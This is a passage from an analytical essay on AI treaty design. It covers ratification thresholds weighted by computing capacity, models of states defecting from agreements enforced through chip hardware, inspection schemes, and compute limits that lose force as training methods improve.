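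With Kyoto's 55% threshold, the treaty could bind the United States while China stayed out, which no American government would accept if it saw China as its main rival. A 90% threshold would ensure that neither country was bound without the other, but it would also let either one stop the treaty from taking effect.

A requirement that two particular states ratify is much easier to meet than the test ban's requirement that 44 do. If each of two states independently had an 80% chance of ratifying, the treaty would have a 64% chance of taking effect. With 44 states, that chance would be only 41%, even if each state had a 98% chance of ratifying.

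The 90% requirement leaves no margin for error, because the American and Chinese shares add up to exactly 90%. If the United States really held 72%, the treaty would also need other states. Lowering the requirement to 88% could let the United States and the other states meet it without China, if China held 12% and the others 13%. The result also depends on how the treaty assigns chips to states. Chips in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would count towards Malaysia's share if the treaty counted by location, and towards China's if it counted by user.

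Drafters could avoid these disputes by naming the United States and China in the text as required parties. When two states hold most of the capacity, a weighted threshold effectively requires both to join anyway.

Counting only computing power would also leave out states that the treaty needs. The Netherlands and Japan have little of it, but their companies make machines that every advanced chip factory needs. The treaty on ship recycling handled a similar problem by counting both fleets and scrapyards. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, is a harder case because it is not a member of the United Nations and most governments do not recognise it as a state. An AI treaty could offer Taiwan the exemption that the ozone treaty gives to non-parties that comply with its limits.

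Whatever formula sets the number of parties, an AI treaty will need the United States. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and that it is working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. But the United States can still join a treaty only if the president supports it and two-thirds of the Senate approves.

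### When staying out means getting ahead

A state outside an AI treaty could overtake the members as well as free-ride on their efforts. If it kept training larger models while the others stopped, it might gain a commercial or military lead, and the more rivals stopped, the greater that lead would be.

In the ten-state example with a trade penalty, an outsider lost 0.6 for each member, and a state was better off joining once five others were in. If an outsider also gains a lead worth 0.5 for each member that stops, its net loss falls to 0.1 per member, and it is never better off joining, even if all nine others are in. The penalty would have to exceed 0.78 per member to bring in the last state.

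Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, modelled this temptation for two rival blocs. Their report concerns AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has done or stop it from breaking rules. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. If one defects, both start to race, and the race may end in a catastrophe that is worth 0 to both. Otherwise one bloc wins, and the loser also gets 0. The first bloc to defect therefore expects:

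value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance that the first defector wins

The bloc stays in the agreement if this value is below 1. The last column of the table gives the chance of winning above which the bloc would gain by defecting.

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Defection pays if the chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
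| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Aarne and Petrie consider a value of 1.5 and a 10% risk reasonable, and conclude that a bloc would need odds of about three to one before defecting. They base the risk partly on a survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

The result depends much more on the value of winning. They estimate this value at between 2 and 10 for a state that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount. In the last row, where it is 3, a bloc would defect even if its rival noticed at once and the race was even. The model also treats being overtaken as no better than catastrophe. If being overtaken were worth 0.3 to a bloc, the figure in the second row would drop from 74% to 68%.

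The paper misstates how high the risk of catastrophe must be before no lead can make defection worthwhile. It gives the threshold as 1 divided by the value of winning, but the formula gives 1 minus that fraction. If the value is 1.5, the risk has to exceed one-third, not two-thirds as the paper's rule implies, so the paper makes agreements look harder to sustain. If the value is 3, the risk has to exceed two-thirds, not one-third, so the paper makes them look easier to sustain.

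Getting both blocs to join an agreement can be harder than keeping them in it, because one starts ahead. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, values winning at 1.5 and faces a 10% risk, it expects 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 the agreement offers. The other bloc would have to add a concession worth more than 0.08 to persuade it to join.

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement by how much of a lead each would give the first state to defect. In one, the chips enforce the rules by blocking forbidden training runs. In the other, the chips only report what they have done, and states remain physically able to break the rules.

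Chips that enforce the rules could give a cheating state a larger lead than chips that only report. A state that secretly bypassed the lock could train freely while its rivals' chips stayed locked, and the rivals might need a long time to unlock their own. With chips that only report, each side can resume training as soon as it catches the other cheating. The first defector then gains little, so Aarne and Petrie think this kind of agreement would probably be more stable.

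The argument has two exceptions. If a state could win decisively within hours of breaking the rules, the others would have no time to respond, though the paper does not find this plausible at present. If an agreement based on reporting collapsed, every state would have its full computing power ready for a sudden race, which might be more dangerous than the one the agreement had prevented.

Quick detection therefore matters more than a severe penalty, but it would take a lot of work. The paper proposes registering chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, placing inspectors at the plants that make the security processors, and taking apart a random sample of the finished devices. If somebody had tampered with a thousand devices and inspectors tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of the altered ones. National intelligence agencies would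 look for secret data centres. Older chips without the processor would need separate tracking until they wore out.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states can accept intrusive inspection of private industry. But unlike a hidden stock of nerve gas, a model in a hidden training run keeps improving while inspectors search for it. Chemical inspectors can also identify a banned substance from a sample, whereas finding AI chips does not show whether they are used to train a forbidden model or run a permitted one.

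### Limits that go out of date

A limit on computing power weakens as developers learn to train better models with less of it, whereas the substances that the ozone treaty controls are as harmful today as they were in 1987. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given model every year, and an agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP. After three years, developers could stay under the limit and train a model that would have needed 8 × 10^24 FLOP when states signed. That is about twice the computing power used to train DeepSeek-R1, which the strict draft would have banned.

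A threshold for entry into force goes out of date as well. Kyoto's threshold was based on 1990 emissions, and the treaty took effect in 2005. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year, the chips counted on the base date would be an eighth of the total after three years, and states that started with little computing power might by then have a lot.

Aarne and Petrie expect that states would have to monitor and renegotiate the technical thresholds. If every change needed a new round of ratifications, the limit would always lag behind, as the ozone treaty's amendments did for years. The ozone treaty has a faster procedure for gases it already controls, which lets its parties tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote that binds every party, including those that voted against. But the United States and China are unlikely to let other states outvote them on their own AI programmes.

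The waste treaty's method might suit them better, since a change to its annexes binds every party that does not object within six months. Either of the two could then refuse a new limit without leaving the agreement. But if methods improved at the pace assumed above, six months of progress under the old limit would have the same effect as giving developers about 40% more computing power.
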